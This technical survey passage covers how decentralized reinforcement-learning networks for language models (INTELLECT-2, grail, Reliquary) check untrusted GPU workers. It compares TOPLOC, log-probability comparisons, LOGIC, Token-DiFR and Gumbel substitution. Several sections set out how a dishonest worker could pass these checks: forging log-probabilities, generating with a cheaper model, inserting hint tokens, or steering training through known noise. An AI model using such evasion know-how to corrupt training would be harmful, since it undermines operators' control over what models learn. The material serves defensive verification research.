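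### Why checking costs less than generating

A worker writes an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, its GPU reads the model's weights from memory again, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. INTELLECT-2's weights took up 62 GB, and a worker that wrote a single 10,000-token answer would read them 10,000 times. A validator already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens in parallel and read the weights once. This single pass gives the same probabilities as step-by-step generation, apart from rounding, because each token's probability depends only on the tokens before it.

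Jaghouar and colleagues estimate that validation is up to 100 times faster than generation, while Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, give a factor of three to five in practice. Much of the difference is probably because workers usually generate many answers at once and share each reading of the weights among them, which speeds up generation.

### Commitments to hidden states

TOPLOC, the main check in INTELLECT-2, concerns the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the final layer computes a score for every possible token. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes the procedure:

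1. After every 32 new tokens, the worker picks the 128 hidden-state entries with the largest magnitude, which rounding disturbs least.
2. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, and sends this with the text.
3. The validator recomputes the hidden state from the submitted tokens. It rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 entries differ in their exponent (the power of two that sets a number's size), or if the remaining digits differ too much.

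In the tests, honest runs on different GPUs and attention routines had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Using a different model produced at least 125, and secretly adding the instruction "Always praise tacos" to the prompt produced at least 67. The commitments take up about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 for the full hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter model. In INTELLECT-2, producing the commitments slowed the workers by about 1%.

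Sources disagree on whether TOPLOC detects a worker that compresses the model to save money. Jaghouar and colleagues write that it does so reliably. The *TOPLOC* paper reports only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit models, which may disappear when the hardware differs. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds miss this compression, although a classifier they trained on the same data detected 4-bit weights from a few tokens.

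A valid commitment shows that the right model processed the text. The commitment doesn't depend on the reported log-probability, so a worker could send a false log-probability with a valid commitment. The validator could detect this by computing the log-probability from its own hidden state, but TOPLOC doesn't include that step.

### INTELLECT-2's tests of the tokens

INTELLECT-2's validators also looked at the probabilities that their own copy of the model gave to the submitted tokens.

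One test checked whether a worker had stopped an answer early, which workers have a reason to do because long answers take more compute to generate. An answer had to either reach the maximum length or finish with an end-of-text token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. This rule also rejects some honest answers. If the model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.05 at some point, an honest worker will stop there one time in twenty, and the test will reject the answer.

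Another test used the distribution of token probabilities. When a model samples its own text, most of the chosen tokens have probabilities near 1. If a smaller model writes the text and the correct model only processes it afterwards, a second cluster of probabilities appears near 0.

If the validators had applied preset bounds to log-probabilities, as they did to rewards, they could have rejected a positive value, which is impossible, or an extreme one such as −20. Those bounds wouldn't have caught a worker that reported log 0.1 instead of log 0.2, since both are ordinary values.

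None of these tests compared a reported log-probability, which INTELLECT-2's trainer ignored, with the correct one.

### grail's direct comparison

grail's validators do make the comparison, and Grail lists it among the hard checks, together with the hidden-state proof and the ending of the text. erfanMhi (2026), in *feat(release): distributed trainer, full SGLang pipeline migration, 5k unique-rollout cap*, describes the version that the project merged into its repository, one-covenant/grail, on April 9, 2026. At each of 32 positions in the answer, the validator computes

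$$d_i=\exp\big(\,|\log p_i-\log\hat q_i|\,\big)-1,$$

where $p_i$ is the validator's probability for the token and $\hat q_i$ is the miner's. The rollout passes if the median of the 32 values is at most 0.10. If the validator computes 0.20 and the miner reports 0.19, $d_i$ is about 0.05. If the miner reports 0.10, it is 1. The limit of 0.10 corresponds to a difference of about 0.095 in the log-probability. A rollout also fails if it has the wrong number of log-probabilities or if the validator can't evaluate one of the chosen positions.

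erfanMhi calibrated the limit on 430,650 honest trials, which covered three types of GPU, three model sizes, two attention routines and batch sizes from 1 to 16. None of them failed. The largest honest median was 0.066, so the limit leaves about 50% of headroom. If the trials were independent, zero failures would put the true false-alarm rate below about 7 in a million, with 95% confidence. They were probably not fully independent, so the real bound is looser.

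The calibration is good evidence that honest miners will pass, but every trial was honest, so it doesn't measure how often the check catches dishonest ones. A match also doesn't show that the miner drew the token with the reported probability, because the miner computes that probability only after drawing the token.

### What a median limits

A median of at most 0.10 means that about half of the checked positions are accurate to within 10%. It puts no limit on the size of the errors at the others. This makes it robust against honest outliers, but it is a weak guarantee for a loss in which one very wrong value can dominate. Other statistics would limit different things:

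| Statistic of the 32 errors | What a low value guarantees | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Median size | About half the positions are accurate | The rest, by any amount |
| Mean size | Large errors are absent or very rare | Many small errors |
| Largest size | Every checked position is accurate | Small errors in the same direction |
| Mean with plus and minus signs | The average log-probability is accurate | Large errors that cancel |

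Suppose one of the 32 reports is a twentieth of the true probability and the others are exact. The median is still 0, while the mean is 0.59 and the maximum is 19. Either the mean or the maximum would reveal the false report.

A limit on the maximum error is difficult to set because honestly reported log-probabilities have outliers too. In Miahi's shared-GPU comparison, 0.05% of tokens were off by more than a factor of 2. At that rate, about 39% of honest 1,000-token answers would contain at least one such token. grail's miners and validators use more similar software, so a limit on the maximum may be more practical there. The project's earlier check applied tolerances to each position separately. The new check records the largest error, but only the median decides whether the rollout passes.

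A check of 32 randomly chosen positions in a 1,000-token answer has only a 3.2% chance of including any particular token. Comparing all the positions would take little extra work, because grail's validators already compute a probability for every token for another test described below.

### A small error in a long answer

Whether a tolerance of 0.095 is harmless depends on how the loss combines the tokens. The table shows the effect on a 1,000-token answer if every reported log-probability is 0.095 too low.

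| Ratio in the loss | False factor | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One per token | 1.10 for each token | PPO's usual upper bound is 1.2 |
| Length-normalized | 1.10 for the whole answer | GSPO's published upper bound is 1.0004 |
| Full product | About $10^{41}$ for the whole answer | Typical caps are 2 to 10 |

With token ratios, the error is smaller than what normal training produces. But it moves a length-normalized ratio 250 times as far as GSPO's upper bound allows, so under GSPO's published bounds, reports that pass the check could remove a successful answer from the update. grail's trainer uses a length-normalized ratio, so the same could happen there if its loss uses the miners' values, although its clipping bounds may be wider.

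The check ignores the sign of the errors, although errors that all have the same sign distort a whole answer far more than random ones. A validator could catch such a pattern by averaging the signed differences.

The noisiest honest trial gives an idea of how much this would help. If its errors were independent and normally distributed around zero, a median of 0.066 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.095, and the average of 1,000 such errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.003. A limit of 0.012 on that average would almost always pass honest answers, and it is eight times stricter than 0.095. But it is still 30 times the distance to GSPO's upper bound, so no comparison of this kind could fully protect GSPO on hardware that noisy. Most honest trials were presumably less noisy, and an operator with well-matched hardware could set a tighter limit.

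### Text that the model didn't sample

grail has its own version of the hidden-state proof. It rounds the largest entries, multiplies them by random coefficients and adds up the results, which takes 4 bytes per checked token. Templar Research originally allowed a small tolerance at 16 positions. erfanMhi later widened the tolerance from 30 to 6,000, so that honest proofs would pass on more kinds of hardware. This makes each position easier to match by chance, and the validators now check 32 of them.

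This proof did not detect either of the early manipulations on grail, the smaller model or the edited opening, so Templar Research added a test of the token distribution.

The validator computes the probability that the correct model gives to each submitted token and checks the lower end of the distribution. The most useful statistic was the 10th percentile, followed by the median. Text from another model tends to contain more tokens that are unlikely under the correct model, which lowers both. Skewness and several other statistics were too noisy. The validator runs the test once on the whole answer, to catch a change of model, and once on the beginning, to catch edits there.

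Unusual prompts can make honest text fail this test, so one failure isn't enough for a penalty. A miner is banned for about two hours only if a significant share of its sampled rollouts fail within a window. A failed hidden-state proof triggers the same ban immediately.

Validators also raised false alarms because they initially ignored sampling settings, so they rejected honest rollouts whose tokens seemed to have a probability of 0. The April 2026 version applies the temperature and the penalty for repeated words before it reads the probabilities. It leaves out top-k and top-p, two rules that discard unlikely tokens before sampling, because rounding differences often change which tokens these rules discard.

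A test of this kind can't be conclusive, because many different texts have similar statistics. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with a related measure, the average log-probability. They adjusted the temperature of a model compressed to 4 bits until its average matched the original model's. A detector based on the average then did little better than chance. grail's percentiles might have worked better in that experiment, but Templar Research acknowledges that it hasn't ruled out some attacks, including ones that use a small model to draft the text.

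### LOGIC compares lists of log-probabilities

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a check developed at Inference.net, which runs models on GPUs owned by outsiders. For each token, the worker reports the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely candidates, which compress to 25 to 31 bytes. The verifier picks ten positions at random, recomputes the lists there and keeps the candidates that appear in both versions. It then pools the reported log-probabilities from all ten positions, does the same with the recomputed ones, and compares the two pools with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The recomputation takes about one second.

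Singh tested LOGIC on 10,000 prompts with a 3-billion-parameter model. A worker passes if the test's p-value is at least 0.95:

| What the worker ran | p-value |
|---|---|
| The correct model, on either of two GPU types | Above 0.999 |
| The correct model, compressed to 8 bits | About 0.150 |
| A smaller model with 1 billion parameters | About 0.006 |

The 0.95 threshold works here because the two pools contain nearly the same numbers. In a standard test of two independent samples, an honest worker's p-value would fall below 0.95 most of the time. Because these pools aren't independent, the p-value is only a similarity score, and 0.95 doesn't correspond to any particular false-alarm rate.

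LOGIC checks reported log-probabilities, but it isn't sensitive to the sampled token's, which is the one that matters for the importance ratio. The sampled token is at most one of the 20 candidates at each position. If its value were false at all ten positions and every other value agreed exactly, only 10 of 200 numbers would be wrong. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions would be at most 0.05, which gives a p-value of about 0.96, so the worker would pass. Singh designed LOGIC to identify the model, and the other 19 candidates are useful for that.

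Singh also argues that LOGIC, unlike TOPLOC, detects a worker that generates with a cheaper model. This holds if the worker reports the cheaper model's log-probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues object that a worker could write the text by any method and then compute the required numbers with the correct model. They are right, and grail's experience with hidden-state proofs shows that paid workers will do this.

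### Fixing the random numbers

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, avoids this by not letting the worker choose its random numbers. Many inference engines sample a token by adding random noise to every token's score and choosing the highest total. If the worker and the validator generate the noise from the same seed, they should nearly always choose the same token.

In the earlier three-token example, the old policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the seed produces noise of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4.

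| Token | Log-probability | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.51 | 0.2 | −0.31 |
| B | −1.20 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| C | −2.30 | 0.4 | −1.90 |

The worker should submit B. If it submits C, the validator records a margin of 2.20, the difference between the totals for B and C. Rounding can change the choice only when two totals are almost equal, so when an honest worker's token differs from the validator's, the margin is close to zero. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens from honest workers matched exactly.

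The validator averages the margins over many tokens, because even a worker with slightly wrong settings often produces more than 95% of the correct tokens. For two models with 8 billion parameters, Karvonen and colleagues needed about 100 to 500 tokens to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, and 1,000 to 5,000 to detect a subtler form of compression. Detection was nearly perfect at these lengths, with false alarms held to 1%. Temperature tuning defeated the detector based on averages but not this one.

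For a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the average margin couldn't reliably reveal a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest workers used different types of GPU. With matching hardware, it could do so after a few thousand tokens.

Token-DiFR adds no work for the worker and requires one parallel pass by the validator. Both sides have to use the same sampling procedure, and Karvonen and colleagues did not test the method with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. If the trainer assigns the seeds, each prompt has essentially one valid answer, so a worker can't generate several and submit the one it prefers. The worker can still withhold an answer, but the gap would be visible.

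The method does not use the reported log-probability, but it makes the report less necessary. If the tokens match the seed, the worker must have sampled from nearly the same distribution as the validator computes, so the validator's own log-probability is close to the true behavior-policy value.

| Check | Tests the reported log-probability? | Shows that the model sampled the text? | Extra data per token |
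|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | No | No | 8 bytes |
| INTELLECT-2's token tests | No | Partly | None |
| grail's log-probability check | Yes, within its tolerance | No | The reported value |
| grail's distribution test | No | Partly | None |
| LOGIC | Weakly | No | 25–31 bytes |
| Token-DiFR | No | Yes, given enough tokens | None |

### Spot checks and penalties

INTELLECT-2 and grail check only a random sample of submissions, and neither has published its sampling rate. If validators check a share $c$ of rollouts and a worker falsifies $m$ rollouts, the chance that the validators check at least one false rollout is $1-(1-c)^m$.

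| Share checked | 1 false rollout | 10 false rollouts | 100 false rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

These are upper limits on detection, because a check can also miss false reports that it examines. If it catches half of them, the 40% in the table falls to 22%.

Spot checks therefore work well against a worker that always runs the wrong model, the case for which Karvonen and colleagues recommend them. They are much weaker against a worker that falsifies a few carefully chosen rollouts.

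Penalties can make up for infrequent checks if the worker cares about money. With a 5% chance of getting caught, a false rollout is unprofitable on average if the penalty is more than 19 times the gain. The two-hour ban in grail costs a miner about 20 windows of income. But a saboteur, who has more reason than a paid worker to falsify log-probabilities, might accept the ban and wait for it to end, or return under another identity.

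### Training before validation ends

In INTELLECT-2, the trainer read only files that the validators had accepted. Waiting for validation added little delay, since it usually took less than a minute, while the trainer needed about 22 minutes for each round in one of the two main experiments. The validators checked only part of the data, so some unchecked rollouts still reached the trainer.

In grail's original schedule, training and validation overlapped. The 100-window experiment made about 320 updates, so a false rollout could influence roughly three updates before the validators finished checking it. Banning the miner afterwards doesn't undo those updates. Choosing miners with good records reduces the risk, but a miner with a good record can still submit a false rollout.

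An operator could go back to the checkpoint from before the false data, but would lose the honest work in those updates. The trainer could instead wait one more window before using the text, which would make the text about three updates older, on top of a lag of up to eight in grail's experiment. Waiting looks like the better choice because training tolerated stale text well in that experiment. If grail now trains only on validated rollouts, as one-covenant describes, it already waits.

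### Why use the reported value at all?

Once a validator has recomputed a log-probability, the trainer has little reason to use the worker's value. The worker's value can add only the exact rounding of the engine that generated the token, which the VeXact experiments showed can matter for stability. But any check has to tolerate honest rounding differences, so it can't distinguish them from forged errors of the same size. In grail, the reported value doesn't reflect the engine's rounding anyway, because the miner computes it with a second copy of the model instead of taking it from the engine.

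For rollouts that a validator has checked, the trainer should therefore use the validator's value by default. An operator who needs the engine's rounding could accept the worker's report if it falls within a narrow band around the recomputed value, and otherwise move it to the nearest edge of the band. With a band of 10%, no false report could change a token's weight by more than about 10%, whichever tokens the worker chose. A median doesn't give that guarantee. Ratios for whole answers would still need a separate limit on errors that all point in the same direction.

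The main obstacle is still coverage, since validators check only a sample of the rollouts. Recomputing the log-probabilities takes less extra work if the trainer selects its data first. Grail's experiment had a surplus of rollouts, so the trainer would have had to recompute only a quarter to a third of them.

A network that also fixes the random seeds does not need the reports. Reliquary takes this approach and accepts workers based on how often their tokens match the expected ones.

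## Can training correct for stale workers without using their probabilities?

Training can correct for part of the mismatch using only the tokens that workers send. Gumbel substitution, which Reliquary uses, removes nearly all of the pull toward the worker's distribution. It doesn't correct the earlier text or the reward, which still depend on the worker's version of the model. Other recent methods drop the importance ratio, but several keep the worker's log-probability elsewhere in the loss, where a false value can reverse the direction of an update.

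### Signal and drift

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, separate the uncorrected update into a useful part and a harmful one. Take one position in an answer, with the text before it fixed. Let $s_v=\nabla\log p_v$ for each possible token $v$, let $y$ be the token the worker drew from $q$, and let $R$ be the reward or advantage. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s_y]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\sum_v q_v s_v}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,s_y)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

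The signal depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The drift depends on the rewards only through their average and points in the direction of supervised training on the worker's text. If $q=p$, the drift is zero.

Suppose the three-token model is partway through an answer that is going well, and the expected advantage is +0.5 whichever token comes next, so there is nothing to learn at this position. The worker's probabilities $q$ for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the current policy's probabilities $p$ are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The average uncorrected gradient on the three scores is $0.5(q-p)$, or +0.15 for A, 0 for B and −0.15 for C. This update moves the policy back toward the worker's outdated probabilities, undoing some of the earlier training.

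GRPO's baseline doesn't prevent this drift. It makes the advantages average to zero over whole answers, but the expected advantage at a given position is positive after a good start and negative after a mistake. Exact importance ratios remove the drift, but truncating them at 2 brings some of it back, in this case +0.03 for A and B and −0.06 for C.

Drift can build up when the worker's distribution always differs from the trainer's in the same way, for instance because the worker compresses the weights. The trainer moves toward the worker and publishes new weights, but the worker compresses those too, which recreates the gap. Marek and Ryabinin tested this by slightly altering the worker's weights while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Countdown. When all the text was generated in advance, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When the worker kept receiving new weights,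 those rewards gave the least stable training. This supports their view that the worker's changing distribution causes more trouble than the size of the mismatch.

### Score centering needs more numbers from the worker

Their remedy, score centering, subtracts the average $\sum_v q_v s_v$ from each token's gradient. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *Sampler Replay*, prove that the gradient on the model's scores then becomes

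$$A\,(e_y-q)\quad\text{instead of}\quad A\,(e_y-p),$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. Averaged over tokens from $q$, the new expression is zero whenever the advantage is constant.

The trainer therefore needs the worker's probability for every token in the vocabulary, including the ones it didn't sample. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, storing these probabilities takes about 608 KB per position, or 20 TB for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens and fill in the rest from the trainer's probabilities. Storing 32 worked equally well.

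Score centering performed best under heavy compression, reaching 30% training accuracy in a 30-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit sampler and a 4-bit cache. Truncated ratios reached 12%, and every other method stayed below 5%. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best combined with truncated or masked ratios, because the signal is still an average over the worker's distribution. These tests used short texts and deliberately severe mismatch.

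Nobody seems to have tested score centering with false reports, but their effect can be worked out from the formula. If the worker reports $\hat q$ instead of $q$, a constant advantage $A$ leaves an average gradient of $A(q-\hat q)$. If the worker in the example swaps its reported probabilities for A and C, the leftover gradient is +0.25 for A and −0.25 for C, which is worse than no correction.

If the reported probabilities are valid, the harm per token is limited, because no token's score gets a gradient larger than the advantage. With an uncapped importance ratio, the gradient has no limit. But the worker can falsify 128 numbers at each position and use them to lower the scores of tokens it never sampled.

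Accurate probabilities may not be enough either. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the subtracted average must be taken over the distribution that produced the training data, including any selection by outcome. A worker that reports its probabilities correctly but submits only some of its answers breaks this condition.

Sampler Replay requires even more data from the worker, because it inserts the worker's recorded hidden states and scores, plus the routing choices of a mixture-of-experts model, into the trainer's calculation. Aghajohari and colleagues argue that training should improve the sampler because it is the model people will use. Their method scored 55.9% on box-pushing puzzles, against 45.6% for score centering, though the two reached the same peak on a 30-billion-parameter model. Their argument for improving the sampler fits a company with one inference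 engine, but an open network has many different samplers, none of which is the model it intends to publish. Every recorded hidden state would also be another unverified report from a worker.

### Gumbel substitution, step by step

Fanucci and El Hassani leave the worker's probabilities out and change the token that the trainer learns from:

1. As in Token-DiFR, the worker samples with noise that it can't choose. The noise comes from a code that the coordinator, a trusted machine that hands out prompts, gives to the worker.
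2. The trainer runs its latest checkpoint over the submitted text, adds the same noise to its own log-probabilities, and finds the token it would have picked.
3. The loss raises or lowers the probability of the trainer's pick. The worker's text stays in place as the context.

With $h_{i,t}$ for the worker's text before position $t$ of answer $i$, $v^*_{i,t}$ for the trainer's pick and $N$ for the number of tokens, the loss is

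$$L=-\frac1N\sum_i A_i\sum_t\log p_\theta(v^*_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t}).$$

The noise has a Gumbel distribution: each value is $-\ln(-\ln U)$ for a random $U$ between 0 and 1. This makes the token with the highest total an exact random sample from the model's distribution. The worker's token is therefore a sample from $q$ and the trainer's pick is a sample from $p$, even though both use the same noise.

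Suppose the noise at one position is 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 1.2 for C:

| Token | Noise | Worker's total, $\ln q$ + noise | Trainer's total, $\ln p$ + noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | **0.39** | −0.30 |
| B | 0.1 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| C | 1.2 | −1.10 | **0.28** |

The worker submits A and the answer continues from A, but the trainer picks C. If the answer earns an advantage of +0.5, the trainer raises C's score by 0.30 and lowers A's and B's by 0.15 each. Over many draws of the noise, it picks A 30% of the time, B 30% and C 40%, and the three gradients average to zero. This removes the ±0.15 drift without using $q$.

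The two picks differ 37% of the time in this example. The disagreement rate is at least the share of probability that $p$ and $q$ place differently (here 30%) and at most about twice that share, so the operator can use it to estimate the mismatch without the worker's reported probabilities.

### When the drift vanishes

The proof is the usual one for a baseline. If a coefficient $c$ doesn't depend on the noise at the current position, then

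$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla\log p_\theta(v^*)\big]=c\sum_v p_v\nabla\log p_v=0.$$

This holds for any hardware, precision or staleness, but real training meets its conditions only approximately:

- The worker must write the earlier text without using the noise of later positions.
- The baseline must not depend on the answer's own noise. In practice, each answer's reward makes up one sixteenth of its group's average.
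- The same probabilities must determine the pick and the gradient. Reliquary's trainer uses a 32-bit final layer for the pick and a 16-bit one for the gradient, which leaves about 0.5% of the probability misplaced.
- The trainer must keep every answer. Reliquary rejects some.

Reliquary's admission rules, or *gates*, require the two picks to match at 90% or more of the uncertain positions, where the trainer's most likely token has a probability below 0.99. The trainer's total for its own pick also can't exceed its total for the submitted token by more than 8, or 1 for the token that ends the answer. In the lab, honest workers with a 16-bit final layer matched at 98.6% of uncertain positions and workers with 8-bit weights at about 97%. Workers with 4-bit weights matched at about 85.5% and failed.

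In the production run, the gates for single answers removed 1.46% of answers, and the rules for whole groups removed at most another 1%. Rejected answers contain more disagreements than accepted ones, so the accepted text probably leans slightly toward the workers' choices. Fanucci and El Hassani give an upper bound for this effect but haven't measured it.

### Credit for the wrong token

Substitution introduces its own error, because the reward belongs to the worker's answer. Suppose C is the right answer. If the worker submits A and fails, but the trainer has picked C, the trainer lowers C's probability even though A caused the failure.

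The table gives the average gradients for A, B and C when the text is a single token. The uncorrected row uses the worker's true average reward as its baseline.

| | C is right | A is right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | −0.12, −0.12, +0.24 | +0.21, −0.09, −0.12 |
| No correction | −0.06, −0.03, +0.09 | +0.24, −0.18, −0.06 |
| Gumbel substitution | −0.03, −0.03, +0.06 | +0.12, −0.11, −0.01 |

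When C is right, substitution gives a gradient in exactly the correct direction but a quarter of the correct size. When A is right, C gets almost no penalty, and the uncorrected gradient points closer to the correct direction than the substituted one does. These two policies are much further apart than a real worker and trainer usually are.

The error is small if the two tokens lead to equally good answers. Fanucci and El Hassani checked this on math problems by generating 8 to 16 continuations from each of 1,000 positions where the picks differed. The expected reward changed by 0.096 on average, compared with 0.103 at other positions with similar uncertainty. Both figures include a lot of sampling noise, but the comparison suggests that disagreements don't fall on unusually important decisions. Nobody has repeated the test on programming or tasks with tools.

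Like token-level importance ratios, substitution does not correct the distribution of contexts. These still come from the worker, so openings that its version of the model writes too rarely stay too rare in the data.

### Results in the lab

Fanucci and El Hassani measured the gradient that remains for a fixed 9-billion-parameter checkpoint when every answer has the same advantage. A perfect correction would still leave about 100 because of numerical error.

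| Worker | No correction | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, 16-bit final layer | 16,382 | 96.5 |
| 8-bit weights | 111,861 | 97.7 |
| Noise added to the weights | 640,223 | 133.1 |

Dropping the positions where the picks differ is simpler, but it made the drift worse. In a separate measurement, the drift rose from 69,000 to 244,000, presumably because the picks differ more often on unlikely tokens, so the remaining data favor likely ones.

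Removing drift doesn't guarantee a better gradient overall. The next table compares each of two gradients with a reference gradient, which comes from a correction that used the worker's true probabilities (masked ratios with score centering). A cosine of 1 means the gradient points in the same direction as the reference.

| Lag in updates | Cosine, no correction | Cosine, substitution | Share of the gradient that substitution changed |
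|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 8.0% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 11.5% |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 17.9% |

In this run, substitution did worse than leaving the gradient uncorrected on fresh text, but better from a lag of four. In a second run, the uncorrected gradient was still closer at a lag of eight, because the drift there was six times smaller. The drift and cosine measurements predate the switch to Gumbel noise. Picks differed more than twice as often under the earlier sampling scheme, so the current method may do better.

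The training comparisons used a 2-billion-parameter model and GSM8K. "Strong" mismatch combines noise in the worker's weights with a lag of four updates. Each number is the average reward over the last 20 steps, and cells with two numbers give results for two random seeds.

| Mismatch | Learning rate | Steps | No correction | Substitution | Correction with true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
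| Strong | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 120 | Collapsed at steps 41 and 44 | 0.82, 0.81 | 0.84, 0.82 |
| Strong | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 120 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Strong | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 272 and 323 | Collapsed at step 184 | 0.78 | Not reported |
| 8-bit engine, lag of four | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 120 | 0.82 | 0.77 | Stopped early |

Under strong mismatch, substitution did almost as well as a correction that used accurate probabilities. But in the 8-bit test, which is closer to what a real worker would do, substitution scored about 0.05 lower than no correction.

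That shortfall might be temporary. Under strong mismatch at the lower learning rate, the uncorrected run was also ahead after 120 steps but collapsed later. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, had already fallen to 0.22 by step 120. In the 8-bit test, however, entropy without correction was 0.39, higher than with substitution, so there was no sign of an approaching collapse. A longer 8-bit run would be needed to tell whether substitution eventually overtakes the uncorrected run.

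### The production run

Fanucci and El Hassani operate Reliquary, so they have an interest in the method's success. From October 22 to November 2, 2026, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 158 steps on 15.75 billion tokens from the network's workers. The picks matched at 97.9% of uncertain positions, and the trainer substituted 1.21% of all tokens. The text was 2.3 checkpoints old on average, with a limit of 16. No step produced a gradient large enough to clip or skip.

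The model improved on all eight held-out benchmarks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 17.3% to 43.6%. Its score on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, rose only from 64.8% to 68.1%. The largest gains were on task types that also appeared in the training data.

The run had no control arm, so we can't tell whether substitution was responsible for the result. An uncorrected run might have done just as well, because this one used the same learning rate as the lab run that lasted until step 184 without correction, had much less mismatch, and stopped earlier, at step 158. The run does show that a network of paid strangers can supply useful training text without reporting any probabilities.

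One indicator, the substituted share, worsened over time, rising from 0.62% in the first 20 steps to between 1.0% and 1.7% later. Most of the decline in matching came from tool use and instruction following, and Fanucci and El Hassani haven't found the cause.

### What a dishonest worker can still do

Workers on Reliquary have no log-probabilities to forge, but they can still choose tokens that don't follow the noise. In an answer with 500 uncertain positions, the gates allow 50 mismatches, and an honest worker with a 16-bit final layer would have about 7. The worker's owner could use the other 43 or so for tokens of its choice. The limit of 8 is also loose, since an inserted token with a probability of 0.001 under the trainer passes about three times in four.

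The network doesn't pay for mismatched tokens, and the trainer never reinforces them directly, but they remain in the context. If a worker inserted a hint at the start of an answer, as a miner on grail did, the hint could still help the rest of the answer succeed, and the trainer would reinforce everything after it.

Reliquary has a partial defense against this. If the trainer's total for its own pick is more than 3 above its total for the submitted token, the coordinator regrades the answer with the trainer's pick in that position. The regrading happens after the update, so a changed grade cancels the payment but doesn't undo the training. This happened to 70 groups in the production run.

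An owner can also exploit the noise, because the code for a prompt reveals the noise for the whole answer. The owner could write the earlier text so that the known noise makes the trainer pick a particular token later. The zero-drift proof doesn't cover this attack. To prevent it, the coordinator would have to reveal the noise for each position only after the worker had committed to the text before it, and workers could then no longer generate text independently.

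Finally, as with Token-DiFR, a worker can't resample its answers but can withhold them. On Reliquary, it has to withhold a whole group of 16 answers and loses the payment for that group.

### Objectives without a ratio

Some recent methods make no attempt to reweight old text. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, introduce OAPL, which minimizes a squared error for each answer:

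$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}-(r-\hat V)\Big)^2 .$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\hat V$ is a baseline computed from the group's rewards, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the worker's policy. The loss specifies how much more or less likely each answer should become, and does not multiply the gradient by a ratio.

OAPL can train on text generated with weights that are many updates old. On competition math, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with OAPL, whose workers received new weights every 50 steps, outperformed a model trained with GRPO on text at most one step old. OAPL training was also stable when workers received new weights every 100 steps. On programming, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with OAPL at a lag of about 400 updates matched a published GRPO-trained model while using about 200,000 training answers instead of 650,000.

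But OAPL takes $\log q$ directly from the inference engine. If the worker reports a log-probability for the whole answer that is too high by $F$, the formula adds $\beta F$ to the advantage. The error acts like a false reward and can reverse the update, whereas an error in an importance ratio can't reverse the update for a single answer. Suppose $\beta=0.01$, one of the values Ritter and colleagues tried, and a failed answer of 1,000 tokens has an advantage of −0.25. If each token's reported log-probability is 0.05 too high, $F$ is 50 and $\beta F$ is +0.5. At the start of training on that answer, OAPL treats it as if its advantage were +0.25.

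The trainer could avoid this by recomputing $\log q$ from the workers' checkpoint. OAPL suits this approach because it discards all stored text whenever the workers get new weights, so the trainer needs only one old checkpoint. Small numerical errors would also matter less than in a ratio for the whole answer. Independent errors of 0.01 per token would typically shift the advantage by about 0.003 over 1,000 tokens.

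In *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (May 2026), Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues propose a variant whose baseline is the group's average reward minus $\beta$. They prove that this makes the target policy more cautious about high-reward answers. With an 8-billion-parameter model and lags of 32, 128 and 256 updates, their variant stayed stable and OAPL didn't. This is weaker evidence against OAPL than it looks, because Ritter and colleagues used separate values of $\beta$ for the baseline and the penalty, while Sakhi and colleagues tested OAPL with one value for both, which their own theory predicts will be unstable.

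A few objectives need no worker probabilities at all:

| Objective | Worker's probability in the loss? | Assumption about the text |
|---|---|---|
| OAPL | Yes | One version of the sampler wrote all of it |
| OAPL with the lowered average as baseline | Yes | The old policy wrote each group |
| GRPO's clip without the ratio as a weight | Yes, to decide what to clip | Tested only on text from older versions of the model |
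| Lowered baseline with no penalty (AsymRE) | No | Tested only on text from older versions of the model |
| Dropping some failures or giving successes more weight | No | Tested only on text from older versions of the model |
| Penalty for leaving a fixed reference model | No | The text covers the answers that matter |

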